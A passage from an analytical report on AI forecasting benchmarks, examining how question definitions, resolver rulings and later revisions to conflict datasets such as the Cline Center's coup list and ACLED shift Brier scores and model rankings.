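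At the 2024 launch, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) had an average Brier score of 0.096, where lower is better. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. By July 2026, entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also became the first to rank above them on market questions, and on 11 August it led by 76.6 to 75.6 on the Brier Index, where higher is better. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

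The human forecasts all date from July 2024, so the comparison relies on adjustments for question difficulty. Those adjustments also make scores from different dates hard to compare. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. According to Dominus, the formula adds the question pool's average difficulty back to every score, and that average had increased as the pool grew.

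The market questions also come with the crowd's forecast. Dominus calculates that a forecaster who resubmitted that forecast would score 70.9. ForecastBench's baseline models, which have simple prompts, score 68.1 with the crowd's forecast and 51.5 without it. Traders bet on how the platform will resolve a question, so the price includes their guess about how it will interpret unclear terms. A model that copies the price can therefore benefit from the traders' close reading of the criteria without reading them itself.

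The overall score is the average of the market score and the dataset score. In the superforecasters' score, 57 resolved market questions count as much as 521 dataset questions, so each platform ruling has about nine times the weight of a dataset answer.

### Metaculus's AI tournaments

Metaculus runs a benchmark called FutureEval, which includes three large tournaments a year for AI forecasting bots. Each has 300 to 500 questions, some custom-made and the rest from its main site (Metaculus, 2026). Experienced Metaculus staff write and curate the questions, so a person usually chooses the definition with a particular question in mind. Writers can refer to a list of standard definitions on the site. Some defaults apply unless the question overrides them. For example, deadlines are in Coordinated Universal Time, so if soldiers in La Paz overthrew Bolivia's president at 9 p.m. on 30 June, the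 coup would count as happening on 1 July.

The standard prompt that Metaculus uses for its own bots gives the model the definition of the event. It contains the question's background, resolution criteria and fine print, a summary of recent news, and a statement that the criteria have not yet been met. Outside developers, who enter most of the bots, can write their own prompts.

Under its competition rules, Metaculus makes the final decision on every question "at its sole discretion". It likens resolution criteria to a legal contract and tries to follow the written text. Metaculus annuls a question if the facts are clear but an assumption behind it has failed, and resolves it as ambiguous if the facts are too uncertain. It doesn't score the question in either case. The 2026 uprising in Niger could well lead to an ambiguous ruling on a question about coup attempts.

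Annulling questions with unclear criteria is fair to forecasters who read those criteria differently, but it also removes some of the events for which definitions matter most. Metaculus's comparison between bots and its professional forecasters leaves out annulled questions and any others with resolution problems. The comparison is therefore a cleaner measure of forecasting skill on clear questions, but it provides little evidence of how well bots or professionals anticipate difficult rulings.

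On those clear questions, the bots have nearly caught up with the professionals. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professionals beat a team of the best bots by about 20 points per question on Metaculus's head-to-head scale. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that the professionals' lead in the summer 2026 tournament was 0.26 points, which is not statistically significant.

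Metaculus also runs MiniBench, a series of two-week contests with about 60 questions each. Software creates and resolves all the questions. Metaculus expects the results to be slightly noisier than those of its main tournaments, and one likely reason is that software rules on questions with unclear criteria.

### Sets built from prediction markets

Other researchers take both the question and the answer from a prediction market. This gives them questions that people cared enough about to bet on, and a crowd probability for comparison. The market's question writers choose the definitions, and the market settles doubtful cases through its dispute process.

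To test AIA Forecaster, Alur and colleagues selected 322 questions from a prediction market and posed each one as of five different dates, for a total of 1,610, so one doubtful ruling by the market would affect five answers. They gave the model each question's posted closing date but not the date it actually resolved. The resolution date would give away the answer to a question of the form "Will X happen by Y?", which can resolve early if X happens.

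Studies differ in how much of the market's definition they show the model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the full criteria for the question "Israel x Iran ceasefire broken by July 11?" A drone, missile or air strike by either country on the other's soil, embassies or consulates counts as a breach. Missiles that the other side intercepts don't count, even if they land and cause damage. The answer comes from "a consensus of credible reporting".

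A model given only the question's title would probably treat a wave of intercepted missiles as the end of the ceasefire. A model given the full criteria may still not read them carefully. In the same example, an AI-generated summary of search results concludes that missile strikes on 24 June 2025 clearly met the criteria, but its reasoning doesn't mention whether those missiles were intercepted.

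*LEAF* (2026) takes its answers from Polymarket. Its published prompt template has places for the question, the target outcome and the evidence, but none for the resolution criteria. Unless the question text includes those criteria, the model has to guess them, so the scores measure both how well it predicts the event and how well it guesses the criteria.

Polymarket also supplies questions to ForecastBench, to the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, and to Polymarket-Sim. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) introduces Polymarket-Sim, which each day takes 30 heavily traded questions that are expected to resolve the next day. One disputed ruling on Polymarket can therefore affect several benchmarks, and agreement between their results would not show that the ruling was right.

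Wang and colleagues also provide a rare measure of how much the terms vary between question writers. Besides using market questions, they had AI agents write new ones, then searched Polymarket for contracts on the same events and found 21 matches. Two had identical terms, and the other 19 differed in the source used to settle the question or the rule for postponed events. The two versions would often get the same answer, since different sources usually report the same result. But a model's forecast for one version could be wrong for the other, and few people would notice the difference from the titles. A second AI system had already reviewed the agents' questions for clarity, so the terms could differ even when both versions were clear.

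### Questions about coups and leaders

ForecastBench has no coup dataset, so any coup question in it has to come from a platform. One of those platforms is the RAND Forecasting Initiative, whose question about coups in Africa counted self-coups.

In an AI tournament in the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus asked whether there would be a successful coup in Africa or Latin America before July. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* uses this question and 112 other yes-or-no questions from the tournament as a test set. Of the 113 questions, 25 resolved yes, so a constant forecast of 22% would have a Brier score of 0.17. The word "successful" excludes failed attempts, but under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule, a coup in the last days of June would not yet have been confirmed as successful by the deadline.

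Questions about whether a leader will be in office are easier to resolve than questions about coups, because it doesn't matter how the leader leaves. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes "Will Nicolás Maduro be president of Venezuela on 11 January 2025?" But the United States and several other governments held that Edmundo González had won Venezuela's 2024 election. The question's title alone doesn't specify whether "president" means the person who controls the government or the one with the better claim to the office.

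An older question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative was whether Vladimir Putin would "cease to be the president" of Russia before 1 March 2023. Going by the question's title, the answer would be yes if he died in office, was removed in a coup, or handed the presidency to an ally and continued to run the country. Archigos would record no exit in the last case, because it tracks the effective ruler.

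### Cheap and consistent, or explicit and varied

The table shows who controls the definition in each kind of benchmark.

| Questions | Who chose the definition | What the model receives | Who decides doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, datasets | The dataset's compilers; the template adds a threshold | The question, a link to the data and often the latest value | The dataset's coders |
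| ForecastBench, markets | The platform's question writers | The question, the platform's criteria if available and often the crowd's forecast | The platform |
| Metaculus's main AI tournaments | Metaculus's writers and editors | The full criteria, in Metaculus's own bots | Metaculus's administrators |
| MiniBench | An automated system | Depends on the bot | An automated system |
| Sets built from prediction markets | The market's question writers | From full criteria to the question alone | The market |

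Dataset questions cost almost nothing to produce, and ForecastBench got thousands of them from one template and one dataset. They are also consistent, so a forecaster who learns what ACLED counts as a protest can apply that knowledge to every protest question, and differences between two models' scores are unlikely to result from differences in wording.

The same consistency means that an odd choice in the codebook affects every question from that dataset, usually in the same direction, so averaging over more questions doesn't remove the error. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that developers now know the sources and can prepare for them, whereas the superforecasters first saw the questions in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in this criticism, but the point is sound. A developer can train a model on ACLED's past data until it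 has learned the coders' habits, and part of the model's advantage would disappear if the same questions were resolved with another dataset.

Someone writing a question by hand can anticipate doubtful cases and tell every forecaster how they will be counted, as the writer of the ceasefire question did with intercepted missiles. But this takes time for each question, and the next writer may decide differently. In a large set, errors in separate questions are more likely to cancel out than one error repeated throughout a dataset. However, if a set has only a handful of coup questions, each writer's choices can have a large effect on the results.

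A question can also combine the two methods. One question on the RAND platform was whether, between September 2022 and August 2023, ACLED would "record 1,000 or more civilian fatalities in India", so ACLED's count decides the answer. Ryan-C (2026) gives more detail in a question on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open about deaths in the United States from conflicts and protests during 2026. The question names the ACLED file that will settle it and explains that each date in the file is the first day of a seven-day week, so "15-November-2025" covers 15 to 21 November. This explanation prevents an error of up to six days at either end of the count. Forecasters still have to read ACLED's codebook to know which killings count as deaths from conflict.

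## How much can a change of definition move a model's score?

Changing a definition affects a model's score only when it changes the answer to a question. In the simplest case, one question's answer changes from no to yes while the forecast stays the same.

### One changed ruling

A forecast of p gets a Brier score of p² if the answer is no and (1 − p)² if it is yes. Changing the ruling from no to yes therefore changes the score by (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, and changing it from yes to no changes the score by 2p − 1.

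| Forecast | Change in Brier score when a no becomes a yes (lower scores are better) |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | +0.96 |
| 0.1 | +0.80 |
| 0.3 | +0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | −0.80 |

When a change of definition reverses an outcome, the score moves most if the forecast was confident and not at all if it was 0.5. Coup forecasts are especially exposed because the sensible forecast for most countries is close to zero. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, calculate that at a base rate of 5%, perfect foresight improves the average score by only 0.0475 over always forecasting 5%. If a new definition turns a "no" into a "yes" on a question where the model forecast 0.02, the score on that question worsens by 0.96, about as much as perfect foresight would gain over twenty questions.

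How much a change of definition affects rankings depends on how far the models' forecasts differ. If model A forecasts p and model B forecasts q, changing the outcome from no to yes moves A's score relative to B's by (1 − 2p) − (1 − 2q), or 2(q − p). If both forecast 0.02, both scores worsen by 0.96 and the models' order stays the same. Over n questions, the gap between their average scores moves by 2/n times the sum of q − p over the questions changed this way.

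This formula gives a rough idea of how few changed rulings could alter a real ranking. In tests by Bosse and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 0.149 and GPT-5 Mini 0.155 on 1,499 questions. If the two models' forecasts differed by 0.5 on every affected question, always in the same direction, about nine changed rulings (0.6% of the questions) would close the gap. If they differed by 0.2, it would take about 23. These are worst cases, since in practice some changes would help one model and some the other.

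Bosse and colleagues also checked their ranking with a bootstrap, which draws thousands of new question sets at random from the original one. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini in 99.1% of these sets. But each question keeps its ruling in every draw, so a bootstrap measures luck in the choice of questions and can't detect a problem with the rulings.

One changed ruling moves a score more when the question set is small. The superforecasters' market score on ForecastBench covers 57 resolved questions and was 75.6 on the Brier Index in August 2026, equivalent to an average Brier score of about 0.060. If a new definition changed the answer to one of those questions from no to yes, and the superforecasters had given it a probability of 0.1, their average Brier score would rise by 0.8/57, or 0.014, and their index would fall to about 72.9. Cassi AI led them by only 1.0 point on those questions. ForecastBench's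 adjustment for difficulty would probably cancel part of the change, because a question that surprised everyone would count as harder.

### Two hundred questions

In an invented example, a benchmark asks 200 questions of the form "Will there be a coup in country X this year?" Six resolve yes under both a narrow and a wide definition of a coup, because soldiers took power. Four resolve yes only under the wide definition, because the attempts failed. The other 190 resolve no. These proportions are close to those in the Cline Center's data.

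Two models, N and W, both give 0.6 to the six clear cases and 0.02 to the 190 quiet countries. For the four contested cases, N gives 0.1 and W gives 0.6. Under the narrow definition, N's squared errors are 6 × 0.16 for the successful coups, 4 × 0.01 for the contested cases and 190 × 0.0004 for the rest. They add up to 1.076, an average of 0.0054. Under the wide definition, N's squared error on each contested case rises from 0.01 to 0.81, which brings the total to 4.276.

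| | Brier score, narrow | Skill, narrow | Brier score, wide | Skill, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model N | 0.0054 | 0.82 | 0.0214 | 0.55 |
| Model W | 0.0124 | 0.57 | 0.0084 | 0.82 |
| Constant forecast of the base rate | 0.0291 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0 |

The skill columns compare each model with a constant forecast of 0.03 under the narrow definition and 0.05 under the wide one, and higher skill is better. Either table of results alone would show a clear winner, but which model wins depends on the four contested cases, which are 2% of the questions. Two of them would be enough to change the winner, because N leads by 0.007 under the narrow definition and each case that changes moves the gap by 0.005.

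Some other measures would hardly change. Researchers often report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen yes question has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen no question, with ties counting half. N gives every quiet country 0.02 and every other country at least 0.1, and its AUC is 1 under both definitions. W's is 0.99 under the narrow definition and 1 under the wide one. N picked out the countries at risk equally well under both definitions, but its forecasts for the four contested cases were too low for the wide one. Someone with past data coded by the wide definition could have corrected them.

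Suppose a third model, H, gives the contested cases a probability of 0.5, as if the two definitions were equally likely. It scores 0.0102 under either definition. Its average over both definitions is the best of the three, ahead of W's 0.0104 and N's 0.0134. But H never ranks first under a single definition, because either W's or N's forecasts fit that definition better.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a series of flips of coins that all lean the same way, though nobody knows whether towards heads or tails. A forecaster who honestly says 50% every time always finishes behind one who guesses the direction correctly. Paleka and colleagues also note that the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest deliberately gave answers that maximised the chance of winning, at the expense of accuracy on individual questions. If a benchmark has many entrants and an unclear definition,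 its winner could therefore be a model that only guessed the definition correctly, even if no developer intended to gamble.

### Errors at random

Some wrong rulings have nothing to do with definitions. A resolver misreads a date or overlooks a report. Suppose that every ruling has the same chance e of being wrong, regardless of the question and the forecast. If the true outcome is y, a forecast of p has an expected score of

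(1 − e)(p − y)² + e(p − (1 − y))².

The two squares are p² and (1 − p)² in one order or the other, so they always add up to p² + (1 − p)². Writing B for the score that the forecast would get with a correct ruling, the expected score becomes

(1 − 2e)B + e(p² + (1 − p)²).

The factor 1 − 2e shrinks the real differences between forecasters. The rest of the formula is a penalty that grows with confidence, from e/2 for a forecast of 0.5 to e for a forecast of 0 or 1. A perfect forecaster, with B = 0 and every forecast at 0 or 1, therefore scores e. If 5% of rulings are wrong, that score is 0.05, while a constant forecast of 0.5 still scores 0.25.

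Random errors in rulings also favor hedged forecasts. If an event has true probability q, the probability of a yes ruling is q + e(1 − 2q), which is closer to 0.5. A forecaster who reports q has an expected score that is worse by e²(1 − 2q)² than that of the best forecast. If the event is certain to happen and e is 0.05, the best forecast is 0.95, which scores 0.0475 on average, compared with 0.05 for a forecast of 1.

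Alur and colleagues found that language models often answer 0.95 when the outcome is certain, on the grounds that something unexpected might happen. The researchers treat this as a bias, and it is one if the model is forecasting the event itself. But if the model is forecasting how the question will be resolved, and one resolution in twenty is wrong, 0.95 is the right answer.

The gain from hedging is small under the Brier score because the gain depends on e². It can be larger under the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the recorded outcome and has no upper limit. If a question wrongly resolves yes, a forecast of 0.001 scores 6.9, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1.

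Paleka and colleagues analysed a simple hedge under the logarithmic score, which is to report the true probability but never go outside fixed limits. If a share e of rulings is wrong and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best lower limit is 2e/(1 + 2e) and the best upper limit is one minus that value. With 5% of rulings wrong, the limits are about 9% and 91%, and the gain is only about 0.005 on an average score of 0.55. Fixed limits are a crude hedge, and because the logarithmic score is strictly proper, the best forecast for an event with true probability q is still q + e(1 − 2q). At the same error rate, that is 0.95 for an event that is certain to happen. Honest forecasts would lose more on a set made up mostly of rare events, because many more of them would be close to zero.

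Weather forecasters have dealt with this problem for longer, since thermometers and storm reports contain errors too. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) gives the general rule that noise in the data used for checking tends to favour more spread-out forecasts. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, proposed scores that correct for it, and Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, did the same for any strictly proper score. When false yes and false no rulings are equally likely, the corrected score is

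[(1 − e) × (score under the recorded answer) − e × (score under the opposite answer)] / (1 − 2e).

For a forecast of 0.1 and an error rate of 2% in each direction, the corrected score is about 0.827 if the recorded answer is yes and −0.007 if it is no. Although one of these scores is negative, the average is correct. If the true answer is no, the resolver records no 98% of the time, so the expected score is 0.98 × (−0.0067) + 0.02 × 0.8267, or 0.01, which is what the forecast would have scored with a perfect resolver. The correction also adds random variation. Liu and Chen show that the variance grows as the error rates rise, and when the two rates add up to 1, the recorded answer carries no information about the true one and no correction is possible.

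### Errors that fall together

Random errors and a change of definition can alter the same number of rulings but affect scores very differently. In the invented example, a random error rate of 2% would produce four wrong rulings on average, and the switch to the wide definition also changes four. The random errors would raise N's expected score under the narrow definition from 0.0054 to 0.0241 and W's from 0.0124 to 0.0307, so N's lead would barely change, from 0.0070 to 0.0066.

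The change of definition alters exactly the four contested cases. Most random errors would instead fall on the 190 quiet countries, where the models agree and so are penalized equally. Random errors would reverse the models' order only if they included at least two of the contested cases, which has a probability of about 0.2%.

Random errors make both models look less skilful. False yes rulings among the quiet countries would raise the recorded base rate from 3% to almost 5%, and the models' skill over a constant forecast would fall to about 0.48 for N and 0.34 for W. But with 2,000 questions in the same proportions, random errors would be extremely unlikely to reverse the models' ranking. Under the wide definition, however, those questions would include 40 contested cases instead of four, and W would still win by exactly the same margin.

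Wrong labels in other AI benchmarks also tend to come in groups. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) inspected suspicious items in general tests of language models. Many were wrong because the label followed the rule used to build the benchmark, even when the other answer better fitted the intent of the question. Later benchmarks inherited other errors from an older dataset, sometimes in many variants of the same item. The audit concludes that such items may still be usable for training, where errors average out over many examples, but are poor for ranking models. A forecasting template that adopts an event dataset's codebook can spread a coding choice in much the same way.

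The corrections by Ferro and by Liu and Chen don't solve this problem. They assume that, for a given true answer, the chance of a wrong ruling doesn't depend on the forecast. This assumption fails for contested cases, which tend to occur in unstable countries, where forecasts are higher. The corrections also assume that each question has a true answer. In a case like Chad in 2021, only the word "coup" is in dispute, so neither ruling is an error to correct.

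### What happened when researchers changed the labels

The closest real test of these calculations comes from weather forecasting. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI systems, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre, ECMWF. One task was to give the probability of a record-breaking temperature, defined as one above the highest 1979–2017 value for the same place, month and hour.

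Researchers can use either of two standard datasets to check whether a weather record was broken. ERA5 is a reconstruction of past weather on a fairly coarse grid, and HRES-fc0 is the starting point of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts. Wessel and colleagues applied the same thresholds to both and found 622,799 records over land in 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0. Only 317,268 were in both, which is 29% of the records found in either dataset. The overlap between Powell and Thyne's coup list and Marshall and Marshall's is much higher, at roughly 54%.

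The choice of dataset changed the ranking. When forecasts three days ahead were checked against HRES-fc0, WeatherNext2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. When they were checked against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble beat both. The AI systems had given higher probabilities to records that appear only in HRES-fc0, which counted as hits under HRES-fc0 and false alarms under ERA5. In a test on 2020, an AI model trained on ERA5 showed the reverse pattern, clearly beating the physics-based ensemble on ERA5 and coming last on HRES-fc0.

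Statistical tests did not reveal this because, like the bootstrap, they take the recorded outcomes as given. When Wessel and colleagues scored forecasts against HRES-fc0, they found a significant difference from the physics-based ensemble in all 420 combinations of model, score, threshold and lead time.

Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against a third source, readings from 5,778 weather stations. Against these readings, the two AI systems beat the physics-based ensemble by 7% to 19% on records. The stations help decide between the two datasets, but they aren't fully independent because their readings feed into both. A version of Ferro's correction that lets the error rates vary with the forecast also put the AI systems ahead, whichever dataset it treated as the truth. However, this version is not a proper score, so it could reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs.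 Coup researchers can look for better evidence about an uprising, but no measurement can settle which definition of a coup to use.

The results for medical trials are more reassuring. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four language models for the probability that each of 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion, and scored the same forecasts under three definitions. The widest counts any trial that stopped early as not completed. A stricter one leaves out trials that stopped because of money, recruitment or the sponsor's decisions. The strictest keeps only the early stops that the registry attributes to a lack of benefit. The table gives the Brier scores.

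| | Any stop | Without administrative stops | Lack of benefit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 675 | 578 | 541 |
| Share completed | 75.4% | 88.1% | 94.1% |
| Constant forecast | 0.193 | 0.106 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.101 | 0.099 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.129 | 0.111 | 0.095 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.130 | 0.112 | 0.096 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.223 | 0.218 | 0.201 |

The four models rank in the same order in every column, but their skill changes with the definition. Claude Opus 5.5's Brier score is 48% lower than the constant forecast's under the widest definition, 7% lower under the middle one, and 56% higher under the strictest. Its raw Brier score improves as the definition gets stricter, so a reader who looked only at that score would conclude that the model did best under the strictest definition, where it did worst relative to the constant forecast.

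The models had ranked the trials well, but their probabilities of completion were too low for the strictest definition. Fezzi then applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve that adjusts forecasts to match observed frequencies. Fezzi fitted the curve separately for each definition and tested it on trials outside the fitting data. On the strictest definition, all four models then scored below the constant's 0.057. Model N in the invented example would have needed this kind of correction, which requires past answers under the definition in question.

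The study is better evidence about how labels affect scores than about how well models forecast, because many of these trials were in the models' training data. Claude Opus 5.5 returned a trial's exact registry number 69% of the time when given only the trial's design.

The definitions in the cancer study also never change an outcome from no to yes. They only drop trials, which probably helps explain why the ranking held there but changed in the weather study. Dropping cases can still matter. In the invented example, N and W differ only on the four contested cases, so if a resolver annulled those, both would score 0.0053 on the remaining 196 questions.

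### Forecasting the ruling

Ferro points out that when recorded outcomes differ from the truth, proper scores favour good forecasts of the records. A worse forecaster of the truth can then win. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) likewise warns that researchers can pick the wrong forecast as best if the records and the truth would rank forecasts differently. A benchmark therefore rewards the model that best predicts the resolver's ruling, which is the same as predicting the event only if everyone can tell which ruling the event would lead to.

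Suppose a country has a 2% chance of a successful coup this year and a 6% chance of a failed uprising like Niger's, and the resolver would count such an uprising as a coup half the time. The best forecast is 0.02 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.05. A forecaster who wrongly assumed that such an uprising would always count as a coup would answer 0.08, which adds only 0.0009 (0.03²) to the expected score.

If the uprising has already happened and the question is still open, the best forecast is about 0.5. The same mistake then means answering 1, which adds 0.25 to the score. Guessing the resolver's reading matters much more in the weeks after a contested event than on a quiet day. Karger and colleagues designed ForecastBench to issue a new question set every two weeks, so a live benchmark can easily ask about a country during those weeks.

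There is a good case for counting this as forecasting skill. Many events that people want to predict are rulings. Of the 1,499 questions in the set by Bosse and colleagues, 337 are about regulatory and policy actions and 150 about court cases and investigations. Working out how the judges will read a statute is part of forecasting a court's decision. The label itself can also have consequences, as with American security aid to Chad. And a model that skims the resolution criteria will probably skim a client's instructions too.

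The objection is that much of this skill doesn't transfer. The AI weather model trained on ERA5 lost its advantage when the dataset changed, and a model that has learned the habits of one group of coders or one platform's administrators may have the same problem. A diplomat who wants to know whether a president will be overthrown doesn't need a forecast of how the Cline Center will label the attempt. When a benchmark withholds its criteria, a model's score depends partly on whether its default definition of "coup" happens to match the resolver's.

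The two arguments are right about different questions. If the model is given public criteria that settle the case, misreading them is a real mistake. If the criteria leave the case open, the ruling depends on the resolver's habits, and a model that predicts those habits well has learned something of little use outside the benchmark. An average score combines both kinds of question. Separating them would require knowing which questions had contested outcomes, and leaderboards don't usually show that.

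The mixture also makes it harder to measure progress. Ferro notes that variation in the quality of observations over time can hide real changes in performance. A change of definition can also make a model appear to improve. If a benchmark switched from a narrow to a wide reading of "coup" between two rounds, model W's score would improve from 0.0124 to 0.0084, cutting its error by about a third, without any change to the model.

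## Can the right answer change after a question has closed?

A question's answer can change even when its definition stays the same, because coders keep working on their data after the question closes. They add events they had missed, reconsider old ones and correct mistakes, so a benchmark may get one answer in February and a different one in March.

### How the Cline Center's list changes

Since November 2020 the Cline Center has published ten versions of its data and codebook through the Illinois Data Bank, with a log of changes. The first had 943 events, according to an older copy of the log (Cline Center, 2025), and the latest has 1,161. The table leaves out the versions that changed only the codebook and the one that restored a missing label for 6 January 2021.

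| Release | Date | Events | Changes to earlier entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | November 2020 | 943 | Removed events with too few sources, conflicting dates or wrong coding |
| 2.1.0 | December 2022 | 975 | Removed two events; added details about the perpetrators or the leader's fate to others |
| 2.1.2 | February 2023 | 981 | Kazakhstan, 2022 |
| 2.1.3 | February 2024 | 1,000 | Brazil, 2022; the date of a coup in Tunisia |
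| 2.2.0 | January 2025 | 1,094 | Brazil, 1945; Congo, 1968 |
| 2.2.1 | 10 February 2026 | 1,161 | Mali, 2012; Serbia, 2000; Chad, 1979 |
| 2.2.2 | 17 February 2026 | 1,161 | Guinea-Bissau, 2025 |

The log is incomplete. It gives 36 additions and two removals for release 2.1.0, which would bring the total to 977 events, but the release has 975. It also omits what changed in the entries for Mali, Serbia and Chad, so it's unclear whether the answer to a backtest question about Mali in 2012 has changed.

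Release 2.1.3 reclassified the Brazilian event from an attempted coup to a conspiracy. The log dates the event to December 2022 in one place and December 2023 in another. The first date must be right, because the previous release came out in February 2023 and must already have listed the event. It was therefore classified as an attempt for up to a year. A forecast that gave a 5% chance of the Cline Center recording a coup attempt in Brazil in 2022 would have had a Brier score of 0.90 under the 2023 release and 0.0025 under the 2024 one.

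The mistaken "conspiracy" label for Guinea-Bissau, in release 2.2.1, lasted only a week. The log identifies the event only by its number, 40411262025. The number for the attack on the US Capitol, 00201062021, consists of 002, the code for the United States in the Correlates of War list, a standard numbering of states, followed by the date, 6 January 2021, in American order. Read the same way, 404 is Guinea-Bissau and the date is 26 November 2025, the day of the takeover.

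Release 2.2.2 removed the label on 17 February. The log lists no replacement, so the entry probably had a correct label beside the wrong one. If so, the error would mainly have affected searches for conspiracies. By the next day, the Cline Center had withdrawn the data files for release 2.2.1 and added a link to the corrected version on that release's page, so anyone who had named release 2.2.1 as the source for a question could no longer download it.

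In December 2022, the label for 6 January had also been missing for exactly a week. A benchmark that waited two weeks after each release would have avoided both errors, but not the change to the Brazilian case. Benchmarks also have to wait for the release itself. Since 2023 the annual update has come out in January or February, so a coup in March may not appear in the data for eleven months.

### Agreement without new evidence

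Most of the new events in release 2.2.0 came from Powell and Thyne's discarded list, and most of those in release 2.2.1 came from Colpus. Such borrowing can raise agreement considerably, as the invented lists from the earlier comparison show. A has 100 coups, B has 120 and 80 are on both, an overlap of 57%. If A's coders adopt 20 of the events that only B has, A has 120 coups, 100 of them shared, and the overlap rises to 71%. The adopted events have some support because the Cline Center requires two sources for each one, but these could be the same newspaper reports that the other team used.

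Adding events from Colpus should have brought the Cline Center's list closer to Colpus, while adding events from Powell and Thyne's discarded list should have moved it further from their main list. Release 2.2.0 and earlier releases are therefore better for measuring how far the Cline Center and Colpus agree independently. Copying could also change the answer to a question that resolves yes if two datasets list an event, because one team might add the event only after seeing it in the other's dataset.

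### Late reports in ACLED

ACLED adds events every week, many of them late. Razakason and colleagues measured the delay by downloading the data every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and noting when each event in Africa first appeared. They had to save their own copies because ACLED's timestamp changes whenever someone edits an entry, so the current file doesn't show when an event was first added.

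The file of 30 June 2024 had 445 events for the week of 17 June. By 24 December, the count for that week had risen to 870. A question about that week settled on 30 June would have used about half of the December count.

More than half of all events appeared in ACLED's data within two weeks of happening, about 84% within 20 weeks and about 90% within 100 weeks. Some of the late additions come from bulk uploads of old events. On 28 January 2025, ACLED added 3,901 events in South Sudan, all more than 40 weeks old and all from one source. That was over twice as many as the 1,738 it had for the country in all of 2023.

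To find out which events enter the data late, the researchers used a survival model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It estimates the chance that an event not yet in the data will enter it in a given week. An event that appears in its fourth week is counted as unreported for three weeks and reported in the fourth. The researchers left out the largest bulk uploads and followed each remaining event for up to 20 weeks.

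Delays vary with the type of government and event. The model's coefficients imply that, in any given week, an unreported event is about 19% more likely to enter the data in a democracy than in a closed autocracy. In an electoral autocracy, which holds elections that are not free and fair, it is about 19% less likely to enter than in a closed autocracy. Events with more deaths tend to be added sooner. Protests are added fastest, perhaps because their organisers seek publicity. Battles and violence against civilians are the slowest once the model allows for differences between countries, although in the raw data battles are among the quicker types.

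Countries also differ in ways these factors don't capture. In Sudan most reports come in the first five weeks, while in Cameroon they peak around the thirteenth. A single correction for the whole continent would be too large for some countries and too small for others. The study covers only Africa and less than a year of updates, so the delays may be shorter or longer elsewhere.

Entries can also change after they appear. In April 2024, ACLED's *Update Log* recorded a new estimate of the deaths in a 2021 attack on Palma, Mozambique. In September 2024, ACLED corrected the locations of Hezbollah strikes on Israeli military sites near the Lebanese border. If the correction moved any strikes from Lebanon to Israel, Lebanon's count fell and Israel's rose.

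### What a delay does to an answer

These delays can affect ForecastBench's questions about ACLED. In one of the templates that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, the question is whether a country will have more events of some type in the 30 days before the resolution date than in an average 30 days of the year before the forecast. This compares the newest month, which has the least complete data, with a year of nearly complete data.

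Suppose a country has 100 protests every 30 days for a year and then 120 in the next 30 days. Protests have risen above the yearly average, so the right answer is yes. But if ACLED has recorded only 70% of the newest month when the program checks, the count is 84 and the answer is no. A 30% shortfall in one of the twelve months lowers the yearly average by only 2.5%, so protests would have to rise by about 39% for the early answer to be yes. Bulk uploads can later turn a yes into a no, because adding old events to the year before the forecast raises the average.

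Late reports are less likely to change the answers to some question templates than others. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes 40 of ForecastBench's ACLED questions. Half asked about any increase, and half asked whether events would exceed ten times the usual level. None of the second kind resolved yes, and late reports that doubled a count would hardly ever change that. All five yes answers came from the 20 questions about any increase. That 25% yes rate is weak evidence that late reports were holding counts down, because a few violent months can raise a yearly average above the level of a typical month, which would also produce more no answers.

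In its original design, ForecastBench keeps re-scoring dataset questions as the data change, according to Karger and colleagues. In the protest example, a forecast of 0.3 would first score 0.09 and later 0.49. A model's rank can therefore change months after its last forecast.

Outsiders would find it hard to check either answer. *DataSTORM* (2026), which tests AI systems that research large databases, used ACLED's public event files in early 2026 and found that they only covered events up to a year earlier. By the time the public can see the events behind a ruling, the counts have grown, so only someone who saved the old file can tell what the resolver saw.

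### Provisional and final data at UCDP

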